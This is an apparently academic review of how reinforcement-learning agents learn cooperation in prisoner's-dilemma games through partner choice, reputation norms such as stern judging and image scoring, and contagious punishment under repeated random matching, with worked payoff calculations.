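Leaving a partner is simple when an agent has only one, but an agent on a network has many at once, and a defector can exploit all of its partners. Leung and colleagues therefore tested whether agents on their network of 1,000 would still learn to leave defectors.

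The simulation alternated between two kinds of update. In the first, two neighbours saw each other's current move, and either could cut the tie. Agents learned when to do so by Q-learning. After a cut, one of the two, chosen at random, received a random new neighbour, so the total number of ties stayed the same. In the second, agents copied neighbours' moves in the game, as they did on the fixed network.

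Take their hardest game, where b = 2 and c = 1, and let p be the share of cooperators in the population. An agent whose tie is cut has an even chance of getting the new neighbour and otherwise receives 0 from that update, so its expected payoffs are:

| Agent and neighbour | Keep the tie | Cut the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 1 | p − 0.5 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | p − 0.5 |
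| Defector with a cooperator | 2 | p |
| Defector with a defector | 0 | p |

Keeping cooperators and leaving defectors, a rule called Out-for-Tat, is the better choice in every row. Over 90% of the simulated agents followed it within the first 200,000 of a million updates, even in populations that later ended up defecting.

The whole population came to cooperate only when agents revised their ties often enough, relative to how often they copied moves, for cooperators to gather together. When they revised their ties too slowly, defectors had time to exploit their neighbours, and others copied them because of their high early payoffs. Having more neighbours made this worse, since a cooperator had more defectors to cut ties with.

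When defection won, some agents went back to keeping every tie, which Leung and colleagues call loyalty. They conclude that agents have to unlearn loyalty to achieve full cooperation, but the last row of the table suggests that loyalty is mainly a result of defection. When cooperators are rare, a defector that leaves another defector gains only p, which is close to zero, so its experience gives it little reason to prefer leaving. Leung and colleagues also say that the rule for ties and the level of cooperation develop together, and that neither alone causes the other.

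When agents had to follow Out-for-Tat, very fast rewiring reduced overall cooperation. Agents cut so many ties that the network broke apart, leaving isolated pairs of defectors. Each defector had only one neighbour, which the simulation did not allow it to lose, and no cooperator nearby to copy.

These results are good evidence that agents can learn which partners to keep in a game where being exploited is a real loss. They are weaker evidence about independent learners, because the agents copied their moves from more successful neighbours. Leung and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder to maintain if agents also have to learn their moves from their own rewards, since a defector would then profit from many neighbours at once.

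### How much agents must differ

If all agents cooperate equally often, they gain nothing by choosing partners. The policy-gradient model whose agents end up defecting when pairs always stay or always switch can show how much agents need to differ. Suppose its agents, each with a single probability of cooperating, now follow Out-for-Tat, so that a pair stays together only if both cooperated.

Take an episode of two rounds. Let y be the first partner's probability of cooperating, μ the population average of that probability and σ² its variance. If the agent cooperates in the first round, it keeps its partner with probability y. Otherwise it gets a stranger, which cooperates with probability μ on average. Its chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is therefore

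$$E\big[y\cdot y+(1-y)\mu\big]=\mu+\sigma^2$$

because the average of y² is μ² + σ². If the agent defects in the first round, the pair always splits and that chance is μ. Cooperating thus raises it by exactly σ². The partners an agent keeps are better than average, and how much better depends on how widely the population varies.

A better partner in the second round is worth bσ² to the agent. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, and cooperation in the last round brings no later benefit. The overall pull towards cooperation is

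$$\Delta G=b\sigma^2-2c$$

and an agent's probability of cooperating, x, changes at an average rate of 2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG, where α is the learning rate. With no variance, this reduces to the equation for random matching, and everyone drifts towards defection.

Suppose b = 10 and c = 1. If half the agents cooperate 95% of the time and the other half 5%, each is 0.45 from the average, so the variance is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the pull is 0.025. If the two halves cooperate 90% and 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and the pull is −0.4. Both populations average 50% cooperation and look sharply divided, but only the first will become more cooperative.

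The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. In a two-round episode, therefore, no population can satisfy the condition unless b exceeds 8c. The usual example of b = 5 and c = 1 does not meet this requirement, however varied the agents are.

Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet, because only the last round's cooperation is sure to bring no return. For an episode of H rounds, the pull is at least (H − 1)(bσ² − c) − c. With b = 10 and c = 1, this gives:

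| Population | Variance | Pull over 2 rounds | Pull over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate 50% of the time | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 0.16 | −0.4 | at least 10.4 |
| Half at 95%, half at 5% | 0.2025 | 0.025 | at least 18.5 |

At the largest possible variance, b above about 4.2c is enough for episodes of 20 rounds. This threshold approaches 4c as episodes get longer, so 4c is accurate for very long episodes but not for two-round ones.

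The model also probably understates the value of exit, because it draws each new partner from the whole population, whereas in a real pool the agents looking for partners are mostly defectors. If every pair in the 90% and 10% population followed Out-for-Tat at once, only about 37% of the agents in the pool would come from the cooperative half. A good partner would then be harder to replace, so cooperating would raise the chance of meeting cooperation by 0.21 instead of 0.16, just enough to make the pull positive even over two rounds.

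Surprisingly, a rule that keeps defectors together works equally well over two rounds. Suppose a pair stays together only if both defected. An agent that cooperates always gets a stranger, which cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that defects keeps its partner with probability 1 − y, and its chance of meeting cooperation next is

$$E\big[(1-y)y+y\mu\big]=\mu-\sigma^2$$

Cooperating improves the agent's prospects by σ² under the reverse rule too. Out-for-Tat gives a cooperator a better partner than average, while the reverse rule gives a defector a worse one, but the incentive to cooperate depends only on the difference between a cooperator's prospects and a defector's.

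In longer episodes, the benefit of a good partner lasts only while both keep cooperating, so Out-for-Tat has its strongest effect on agents that already cooperate often. The reverse rule, staying with defectors and leaving cooperators, has its strongest effect on agents that often defect, because they stay stuck with bad partners for longer. This rule would have to be imposed from outside, though, since an agent that followed it would lower its own payoff. Neither Leung and Turrini nor Leung and colleagues found it becoming common in the prisoner's dilemma.

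Even when the pull is positive, average learning does not lead to full cooperation in the two-round model. As agents become more cooperative, they also become more alike, and the variance falls until bσ² equals 2c. The pull is then zero and learning stops. In the example with 95% and 5%, learning stops almost at once, with the two groups at about 96% and 6.5%, and average cooperation rises from 50% to only about 51%.

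However, real learners don't follow the average exactly, so there are more differences between agents for partner choice to act on. Each agent learns from a small sample of games, so two identical agents soon differ because one had better luck with its partners. A higher learning rate makes each episode count for more, so agents diverge faster. In simulations that started every agent at exactly 50% cooperation, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators under Out-for-Tat.

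Chance can also make up for too little initial variance. In another set of simulations, with b = 3 and c = 0.1, the agents' initial probabilities had a bell-shaped distribution around one half with a variance of 0.05. At first bσ² was 0.15, less than the 0.2 needed, and average learning alone would have led to defection. Yet under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the simulated populations split into a cooperating group and a defecting group.

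A uniform population is therefore less of an obstacle than the equation for average learning suggests, at least when b is thirty times c, as it was here. But neither rule led every agent to cooperate, and the number that did depended on the starting mix and the learning rate. About 85% of the Q-learners in Leung and Turrini's experiment eventually cooperated in a harder game, but they could respond to a partner's last move, unlike the agents in this model. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Tit-for-Tat probably accounts for part of the gap, because it lowers a defector's payoff even when the defector has found a new partner.

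## The view that a record of past conduct is enough

Researchers who study indirect reciprocity pair agents at random and give each agent a label that its next partner can read. An agent that defects against one partner may then lose the help of another it has never met.

Under this view, agents need to do very little. Each reads one label per encounter, however large the population is. They don't need to remember past partners, leave them or agree to play.

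Punishing also requires no immediate sacrifice, since an agent that refuses to help a badly labelled partner keeps the payoff c it would have given up by helping. But the refusal is itself a defection, and its effect on the punisher's own label depends on the social norm.

### How norms judge a refusal

A norm that considers only the agent's action and its partner's label has four cases to decide, so there are 16 such norms. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, list four that researchers often study. The entries show the label an agent gets after each action:

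| Norm | Helped a good partner | Helped a bad partner | Refused a good partner | Refused a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose agent A has a good label and meets B, which has a bad label because it defected against a partner with a good one. A refuses to help B. In the next round, A meets a stranger that helps only partners with good labels. Take b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, and assume that all agents can read all labels.

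Under image scoring, the refusal gives A a bad label, so the stranger refuses A in turn. A saved 1 by refusing B but loses 5 a round later, which is worth 4.5 now, so helping B would have left it 3.5 better off. The stranger's refusal gives it a bad label too, so it will probably lose help from its own next partner.

Under stern judging, A keeps its good label by refusing and would lose it by helping. Refusing saves 1 and preserves help worth 4.5, so it leaves A better off by 5.5. Agents therefore gain by punishing under stern judging, whereas they lose by it under image scoring. Simple standing falls in between, because A keeps its good label either way and gains only the 1 it saves by refusing. Under shunning, A gets a bad label whatever it does, merely because chance paired it with B.

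### When a good label is worth its cost

Geng and colleagues worked out when Q-learners would keep cooperating under image scoring. Their agents see a partner's label with probability q and otherwise treat the partner as good. Suppose everyone else helps partners that look good and refuses those that look bad. An agent that defects gets a bad label, and with probability q its next partner sees the label and refuses to help. The agent's next action replaces the label, so the effect lasts one round.

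Cooperating therefore raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the next round by q and has no effect after that. It costs c now and brings in b in the next round with extra probability q, so it pays if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must exceed about 0.22. At q = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 40, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 36.95. At q = 0.2, defecting once is worth 40.1, slightly more than cooperating forever. A less patient agent needs partners to see its label more often. At γ = 0.5, they would have to see it at least 40% of the time, and at γ below 0.2 even a label that everyone sees would not be enough.

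The condition holds only if agents must defect against any partner that looks bad. Geng and colleagues imposed this restriction, so their agents learned only how to treat partners that looked good. Without it, image scoring would not keep agents discriminating, because helping a bad partner lowers an agent's payoff by c and earns a good label, just as helping a good one does. The agent does best to help everyone if the label is worth more than c and no one if it is worth less, so it never strictly gains by telling good partners from bad, whatever the value of q.

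*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that image scoring is unstable in evolutionary models because unconditional cooperators spread and defectors then exploit them. Tit-for-Tat fails for the same reason in a fixed pair, where the best reply to it is to cooperate unconditionally.

The "leading eight" norms, which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in evolutionary models in 2004, remove the need for the restriction. These norms can also take into account the actor's own label. All eight label an agent good for helping a good partner and bad for refusing one. They also let a good agent keep its label when it refuses a bad partner. They differ in how they judge three other cases: a good agent that helps a bad partner, a bad agent that helps a bad partner, and a bad agent that refuses one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms. Stern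 judging and simple standing are the only two of the eight that ignore the actor's own label.

Geng and colleagues show that all eight are stable for Q-learners when γ exceeds c/b, provided everyone sees every label and agents rarely explore. The agents here can help or refuse anyone. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ only has to exceed 0.2, the same threshold as for grim trigger in a fixed pair. Cooperation is strictly better above that threshold, so it also survives if partners occasionally miss a label, but Geng and colleagues give no formula for how often partners can miss one.

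### Ten learners under a good norm

Even if cooperation is stable, learners may not reach it. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether learners cooperate under stern judging, one of the best norms according to the theory. Unlike in the earlier partner-choice experiment, they paired agents at random.

Ten Q-learners played for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. A central authority applied the norm to every encounter and made a mistake in one case in 1,000, so the agents only had to learn how to use the labels. The discount factor was 0.99 and the exploration rate stayed at 10%. Anastassacos and colleagues kept the cost at 1 and varied the benefit. They ran each setting 20 times and measured cooperation by average reward over the second half of each run.

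At b/c = 5, stern judging did barely better than a useless norm that labelled everyone bad. At b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Anastassacos and colleagues report that models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict 70% to 75% cooperation for ten agents at b/c = 5.

Neither the agents' impatience nor their random moves can explain why they failed to find a cooperative outcome. Even with a tenth of moves random, a population that followed the norm would help a good partner 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. A good label would then raise an agent's expected payoff in the next round by 4.5, far more than the 1 it gives up by helping. A cooperative outcome was therefore available to the learners.

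### A dilemma becomes a coordination problem

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure to defection being stable even under a good norm. If nobody acts on labels, a good label brings no benefit, and an agent that gives up 1 point of payoff to earn one has wasted it. The agents therefore need to coordinate, because reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect.

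Agents also have to agree on what the labels mean, because a learner receives "good" and "bad" only as the numbers 1 and 0. Suppose every agent helped partners labelled bad and refused those labelled good. Stern judging assigns a bad label for both actions, so everyone would end up with a bad label and everyone would help everyone. This reversed convention supports cooperation just as well as the ordinary one.

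Cooperation suffers when agents split between the two conventions. Agents that follow the ordinary rule always have good labels, and those that follow the mirror rule always have bad ones, so each group helps only its own members. In a large population divided equally, about half of all moves would be cooperative. A good label would bring help from one group and refusal from the other, so it would give an agent no net advantage.

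A little arithmetic shows how much agreement the agents need. Let s be the share of possible partners that help only good-labelled agents, and m the share that help only bad-labelled ones. The rest ignore labels. Helping a good partner earns a good label, which raises the chance of meeting cooperation next by s − m. It pays only if

$$\gamma b\,(s-m) > c$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, one convention has to lead the other by just over 20 percentage points before cooperating is the better choice. When agents start with nearly random moves, neither convention leads, so they correctly learn to defect. Once they all defect, an agent's label makes no difference to how others treat it. Anastassacos and colleagues also point to volatile early behaviour, and to learners that judge defection as if other agents' behaviour would never change.

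### Fixed agents and imagined encounters

Their first remedy adds "seeds", agents that never learn. Seeds help partners with good labels and refuse the rest. In populations of ten at b/c = 5, the other agents reliably learned to cooperate once two were seeds. The shift was sudden and came at the same proportion of seeds in populations of other sizes.

The inequality above suggests why the change came between one seed and two. With one seed among ten agents, a learner meets the seed in one encounter out of nine, and a good label is worth about 0.55, less than the learner gives up to earn it. With two seeds, the label is worth 1.1, which is only just enough, but each learner that begins to act on labels makes them more valuable to the rest.

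Stern judging labels an agent bad for helping a bad partner, so the learners copied the seeds' rule rather than helping everyone. The mirror convention disappeared. Most learners still defected under the norm that labelled everyone bad.

The second remedy changes the reward. After each encounter, an agent also receives a share of what it would have earned against a copy of itself. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that would help its copy earns 4 in this imagined encounter, and one that would refuse earns 0. If the imagined payoff has weight w and the real one has weight 1 − w, losing 1 in the real encounter to gain 4 in the imagined one raises the agent's total reward when w exceeds 0.2. This threshold is again c/b, the level that assortment has to exceed, and Anastassacos and colleagues compare the reward to assortative matching.

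With this reward alone, cooperation rose to at most 75%. Almost 90% of the agents' strategies responded to labels, but in some runs the agents were split between the ordinary and the mirror convention. The imagined encounter cannot resolve this split, because agents following either convention would help a copy of themselves.

The two remedies work well together because seeds establish the convention and the imagined encounter gives agents a reason to cooperate. With the weighting parameter at 0.6, seeding 5% of the population was enough to produce at least 90% cooperation. It is unclear how much introspection this involved, because the paper's formula and discussion are inconsistent about which reward the parameter favours.

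Both remedies give some support to the other views because they rely on more than the record. The seeds are a minority that already cooperates conditionally. The imagined encounter changes the learners' preferences, as researchers who favor changing the learner recommend.

The agents did worse when they also had to invent the norm. In these runs, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter by a rule it was also learning, and it received no reward for judging well. Without help, the population defected. When seeds made up half the population, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the imagined encounter at 0.6 raised this to 80%.

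The learners then settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases, although they could also have found stern judging. Image scoring needs only one piece of information, which may make it easier to agree on. Its main weakness also mattered less because half the population permanently refused bad partners, which kept unconditional cooperators from taking over.

### Learners that did leave defection

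Geng and colleagues report much better results, even though they set every agent's initial estimates to favour defection. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, 100 agents that used image scoring and saw labels 90% of the time moved from defecting against everyone to helping partners that looked good. In separate simulations, agents moved from defection to each of the leading eight strategies, which include stern judging.

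The two studies' stability results are compatible, since cooperation and defection can both be stable under the same norm. Their simulations support opposite conclusions, but several differences in set-up could explain that.

In the image-scoring runs, the restriction on strategies gave the agents a head start. Exploration began at 100%, so at first every agent helped half of the partners that looked good, but none could help a partner that looked bad, even at random. A good label therefore raised the chance of meeting cooperation by 45 percentage points from the first round, more than twice the increase needed to make cooperation worthwhile. The increase would remain large enough until the exploration rate had fallen to about 45%, even if the agents still estimated that defection was better. The 2021 learners lacked this head start because their early moves were random whichever label a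 partner had.

The leading-eight runs are a better comparison, since those agents were free to cooperate with or defect against anyone. Geng and colleagues attribute the agents' escape from defection to chance. Each agent updates its estimates from a small batch of encounters, and an unusual batch can make cooperation look better than it is on average. If enough agents then try cooperating, cooperation does become better. A higher learning rate makes these swings in the estimates larger. Geng and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 in the image-scoring runs, ten times the rate in the 2021 experiment, and let exploration fall to 1% instead of holding it at 10%.

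Another difference is that an agent in Geng and colleagues' model sees its own label as well as its partner's. If it defects and gets a bad label, its next observation includes that label, which it has learned to associate with lower rewards (4.5 lower at q = 0.9). Q-learning includes this loss in its estimate of the value of defecting.

Anastassacos and colleagues say that a learner observes only its partner's label. The next partner's label depends on chance, so on average it would be the same whether the agent had just cooperated or defected. The learning update would then reflect what the agent gave up by cooperating but almost none of what it gained, and the agent would defect whatever the others did. Yet learners in the same study did cooperate once there were enough seeds, which is hard to explain if they could not see their own labels. The paper also classifies strategies by both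 the agent's own label and its partner's, so its description of what learners observe may be incomplete.

Smit and Santos avoided this difficulty by building the connection into the update. In their version of the game, one agent decides whether to give and the other only receives. The recipient credits whatever it gets to its own most recent decision as a donor. An agent that helped a good partner and then received help learns that its earlier decision led to that help, without needing to see its own label.

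Their agents belonged to two groups, and the norm for judging encounters could differ within and between groups. Agents could learn to cooperate fairly across groups, but under fewer norms than stability analysis suggested, and average cooperation was also lower. When the benefit was small, the population needed some cooperators at the start. This agrees with the 2021 diagnosis, even though the update makes the consequences of a good label much easier to learn.

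The experiments therefore do not conflict directly. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Anastassacos and colleagues varied the exploration schedule, the learning rate and the visibility of an agent's own label separately, so it is uncertain which of these made the difference.

### Learners that build the record themselves

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to get agents to cooperate without anyone imposing a norm. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps its own score from −1 to 1 for every other agent, and learns both how to set the scores and how to act on them.

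Before each encounter, an agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours on a social network, a step that Song and colleagues call gossip. It uses the result to decide whether to help its partner. Afterwards, it revises the partner's score based on their last two encounters. Neural networks perform all three steps, and the agent trains them together on the rewards from the game, without being told that a high score is desirable. Players are chosen at random, and the social network determines only who gossips with whom.

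The game was harder than most, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3 (c/b = 0.6). Ten agents learned to cooperate 73% of the time on a network with a few well-connected hubs. In an easier game with c = 0.1, agents with the same basic learning method but no reputation modules ended up defecting.

Cooperation fell to 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, given the same number of training steps. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels too slowly in larger groups, where news has to pass through about three agents instead of one or two. Larger groups may also need more training. Starting every score at 1 instead of 0 also reduced cooperation among ten agents from 73% to 38%.

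COOPER assumes that agents gossip truthfully, which is a serious limitation because self-interested agents have no obvious reason to do so. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the scores they passed on, cooperation fell to 47%.

The experiment also departs from pure indirect reciprocity, because any two agents met about five times per episode and remembered their last two encounters. When Song and colleagues removed the step that uses these encounters, cooperation did not emerge, whereas removing gossip only reduced it. Direct experience was therefore necessary, but it was also the only way evidence about anyone's conduct entered the scores.

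The rules the agents learned look unlike any standard norm. On a network where everyone gossiped with everyone, an agent lowered its partner's score by about 1 after helping it and raised the score by about 1 after refusing. It helped when the score was above −0.3 and refused when it was below −0.6. Two such agents therefore help each other in one round and refuse in the next.

Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They check an agent that defects once when it should have helped and then helps when it should have refused. It gets 0.5 and then −0.3, the same total as the 0.2 and then 0 it would get by following the rule. But under the rule as they state it, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move. A partner that always defected would therefore get 0.5 every other round and 0 in the rest, an average of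 0.25 a round, compared with 0.1 for following the rule.

On the network with hubs, poorly connected agents helped after every recent outcome except mutual cooperation, when they helped only some of the time, so they did not punish defection either. The 73% figure shows that agents can come to cooperate often while building their own scores, but it is weak evidence that those scores protect them from defectors.

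COOPER gave clearer results when a single learner joined nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine defected against anyone whose score was 0.5 or lower, and on their own they would have kept defecting against one another. The COOPER agent learned to earn a high score by cooperating. It also gave the others better scores after they cooperated, and gossip spread these scores until the others began helping one another. The COOPER agent had much the same effect as the seeds, but it had to learn this behavior.

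Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, also report that reputation helps learners. But their agents always play the same four neighbours and can receive reputation as part of the reward, so the result provides little evidence about cooperation between strangers.

### Tracing a payoff back through reputations

Lin and colleagues think the main obstacle is working out how an action affects later rewards. A donation affects how the recipient rates the donor. That rating affects the donor's score, which affects how the next partner treats the donor. The partner's response then changes the partner's own score, and so on through the population. An ordinary learner observes only its own rewards and has to detect these effects among everything else that changed.

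Their method, the reciprocity gradient, calculates the effects instead. In their game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then publicly rates the donor on the same scale. The learner fits a model of each agent's behaviour to the gifts and ratings it observes. It then simulates whole episodes with these models and computes how its total payoff would change if it acted slightly differently.

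For the shortest path, from a donation a to the next donation received, the calculation multiplies three sensitivities:

$$\frac{\partial(\text{next donation received})}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial(\text{next donation received})}{\partial(\text{score})}\cdot\frac{\partial(\text{score})}{\partial(\text{rating})}\cdot\frac{\partial(\text{rating})}{\partial a}$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, and ignoring discounting, the learner gains by giving slightly more if this product exceeds 0.2. Cooperation always requires a difference in the partner's behaviour, and the product is a continuous version of that difference. The full method also adds up all the longer paths. It calculates how the learner's ratings of others eventually affect what it receives, so the learner can adjust those ratings to its advantage.

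In the main test, one learner faced two agents with fixed rules, one that never gave anything and one that gave more when both its own score and its partner's were high. The learner therefore gained by maintaining its own score and raising the second agent's. It earned 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as the benchmark for full cooperation. It did just as well with models it had fitted itself as with direct access to the other agents' true rules. Two standard learning methods, one of which added reputation to the reward, settled on giving almost nothing.

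All the methods found the best response when it was to give the same amount to everyone. The standard methods failed when the learner had to treat partners differently according to their scores, as stern judging requires. Against fixed agents that followed a smooth version of stern judging, the reciprocity gradient stayed between 93% and 95% of the benchmark in populations of 5 to 30.

When each donor faced each recipient only once, the payoff in the main test fell from 99% to 79% of the benchmark. The learner still distinguished between partners when giving, but it rated all donors alike. Here too, repeated contact accounted for part of what looked like the effect of reputation.

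Lin and colleagues make learning easier by placing the learner in a population that already has a norm and never changes. The 2021 learners, by contrast, had to create the behaviour that would make a good label valuable. If everyone else ignored scores, the first sensitivity in the product would be zero, and even a perfect calculation would lead the learner to give nothing. The method can therefore teach an agent to act within a working reputation system, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether several such learners could establish one while each modelled others that were also changing.

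## The view that repeated contact can replace both

Some of the cooperation in the reputation experiments came from agents meeting again. Other researchers argue that repeated contact can be enough, without partner choice or records, if the effects of an agent's behavior eventually reach that agent. They can reach it through the same partner, through a chain of strangers in a small population, or through surroundings that its defection has damaged.

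This view requires very little infrastructure. Nobody has to maintain labels, agree on a norm or give agents a way to leave.

### Two agents that stay together

The simplest case is a fixed pair in which each agent remembers what both did in the last round. Geng and colleagues show that grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift can both be stable in this case if the agents rarely explore. For grim trigger, γ must exceed c/b, which is 0.2 in the running example.

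Win-stay-lose-shift forgives sooner, so it needs more patience. A defection earns 5 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, whereas cooperating would have earned 4 in both rounds. Cooperation therefore pays if 4 + 4γ exceeds 5, or in general if

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

which is 0.25 here. With b = 2 and c = 1 the threshold is 1, which no discount factor can exceed, so only grim trigger can be stable in that game.

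Exploration gives win-stay-lose-shift the advantage. In this version of grim trigger, an agent cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round, so two agents can escape mutual defection if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A patient agent does better to abandon grim trigger and keep cooperating, giving up 1 in payoff each round, until its partner cooperates by accident.

With ε = 0.1, grim trigger is stable only for γ between about 0.23 and 0.89, but win-stay-lose-shift is stable for any γ above 0.32. Even with ε = 0.01, grim trigger fails once γ exceeds about 0.985. Geng and colleagues used γ = 0.999 in their simulations, and their pairs moved from defection to win-stay-lose-shift. Other experiments with fixed pairs, however, ended in defection.

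Tit-for-Tat is unstable at every exploration rate. A partner that plays it responds only to the agent's latest move, so whatever happened in the last round, a patient agent does best to cooperate and an impatient agent does best to defect.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the partner has just defected by accident. If the agent retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 21.6 to the agent. If it forgives, mutual cooperation resumes, which is worth 40.

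Tit-for-Tat can still help agents reach cooperation. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues had agents choose among 100 ready-made rules, each with one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after it defected. The agents moved from always defecting to Tit-for-Tat, and then to a generous version that forgave about a quarter of defections. The most common rule kept changing after that, but cooperation stayed close to 100%. These agents had an easier task than ordinary learners. Their reward for choosing a rule was its long-run average payoff against the current population, so they didn't have to work out which move had led to which later reward.

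### How a defection spreads back to its author

Under random matching, defecting is the better choice only if one agent's move barely affects how the rest of the population behaves. In a small population, one move can have a large effect, even if agents cannot recognise each other.

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) how repeated contact could sustain cooperation. Every agent cooperates until it meets a defection, then defects against everyone. An agent only has to remember whether it has ever met a defection. A single defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the agent that started it. Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), calls such punishments contagious and finds that they don't require agents to be excessively patient.

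For example, suppose six agents, A to F, are randomly paired each round. In round 1, A defects against B and everyone else cooperates. In round 2, both A and B defect. There is a one in five chance that they are paired with each other, in which case the defection spreads no further that round. Otherwise each meets a cooperator, say C and D, who will defect from round 3 on. In round 3, E and F avoid meeting a defector only if they are paired with each other, which again has a one in five chance. Otherwise, all six defect in round 4.

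| Round | Chance of 2 defectors | Chance of 4 defectors | Chance of 6 defectors | Chance that A meets a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A alone defects) | – | – | – | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 90% | 4% |

A meets an average of only 2.5 cooperators, including B, however long the game lasts. It therefore earns a total of 12.5 by defecting against them, which a cooperator would earn in just over three rounds.

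Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, express the patience condition through a single number, the contact rate. Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be the chances in the last column of the table. The contact rate is

$$\phi=(1-\gamma)\,\big(m_1+\gamma m_2+\gamma^2 m_3+\dots\big)$$

This is the share of rounds in which the first defector meets a cooperator, with later rounds counting for less. Defecting earns φb a round on average and cooperating earns b − c, so cooperation pays if

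$$\phi \le 1-\frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, the contact rate φ must be at most 0.8. This requires γ to be at least about 0.46 among six agents and about 0.38 among four. In a fixed pair, a defector meets a cooperator only once, so φ is 1 − γ and the condition becomes γ ≥ 0.2, the threshold for grim trigger. In an infinitely large population, a defector never runs out of cooperators, so φ stays at 1 and the condition fails however patient the agents are.

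### Why victims might not punish

The threat deters defection only if victims carry it out, and patient victims may prefer not to. Suppose γ = 0.9 and B is about to play round 2. Defecting would raise B's payoff in that round by 1. But B has an 80% chance of meeting a cooperator, and if B cooperates too, that partner will keep cooperating for now. Round 3 then begins with three defectors instead of four, which leaves B more cooperators to exploit later. The delay is worth about 1.35 to B, so B does better to cooperate once more.

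Punishing is worthwhile for B only if B is not too patient, with γ below about 0.74. Agents with γ below about 0.46 are too impatient to cooperate, so contagious punishment alone works among these six agents only when γ is between about 0.46 and 0.74.

A public random signal solves this problem by letting the punishment end. At the start of each round, everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is above a cutoff q, all agents go back to cooperating. Otherwise, those that were punishing keep doing so. The number contains no information about anyone's conduct, so it is not a reputation record.

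Camera and Gioffré show that adding the signal has the same effect on both conditions as replacing γ with γq. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the product is 0.63, which lies between the two limits, so agents have enough reason to cooperate and victims of defection have enough reason to punish. Punishment lasts a little over two rounds on average. If the cutoff is too low, defectors expect everyone to forgive them almost at once and have little to fear.

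Larger populations make the problem harder. The effects of a defection take longer to reach the defector, so agents need more patience, and a victim can preserve more cooperation by not punishing. Camera and Gioffré find that it helps if agents can see some moves outside their own pair. Punishment then spreads faster, and a single victim can do less to slow it. Agents gain some information about others' conduct this way, but they still can't tell who defected.

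### A few agents that always defect

If one of the six agents always defected, all the others would be defecting too after 3.5 rounds on average. The agents that punish defection can't target the culprit because they don't know who it is. A public signal would restart cooperation, but the same agent would soon end it again.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, think any large population is likely to include agents committed to fixed rules, since some will misjudge the others or have unusual preferences. They find that even a small share of these agents breaks contagious equilibria. Ordinary agents then think it likely that defection has already begun to spread, even if nobody has defected against them for a long time, so they have little reason to keep cooperating.

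Ellison reports that his equilibrium is robust to small amounts of noise. This need not contradict this result, because cooperation can recover between occasional mistakes, but an agent that always defects leaves no time for recovery. However, exploring learners make mistakes quite often. At ε = 0.1, at least one of six cooperators would defect by accident in about 26% of rounds.

Heller and Mohlin also ask whether seeing some of a stranger's past actions can restore cooperation. In their model, very patient agents in an infinite population see a random sample of their partner's past actions. The answer depends on whether an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector.

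If defecting gains an agent more against a cooperator than against a defector, cooperation can't last, however many of a partner's past moves agents see. A partner with more defections in its sample is more likely to defect again, so an agent that sometimes defects gains most by defecting against partners with good records. This is the opposite of punishing defectors. Agents that always defect then meet at least as much cooperation as anyone else and also get the extra payoff from defecting, so they do best.

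If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, punishing is in an agent's interest and cooperation can be stable. When agents see at least two past moves, all ordinary agents cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, but only some defect after seeing exactly one. Cooperation would collapse if they all did, because each defection would lead to at least two more on average. If none did, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no risk.

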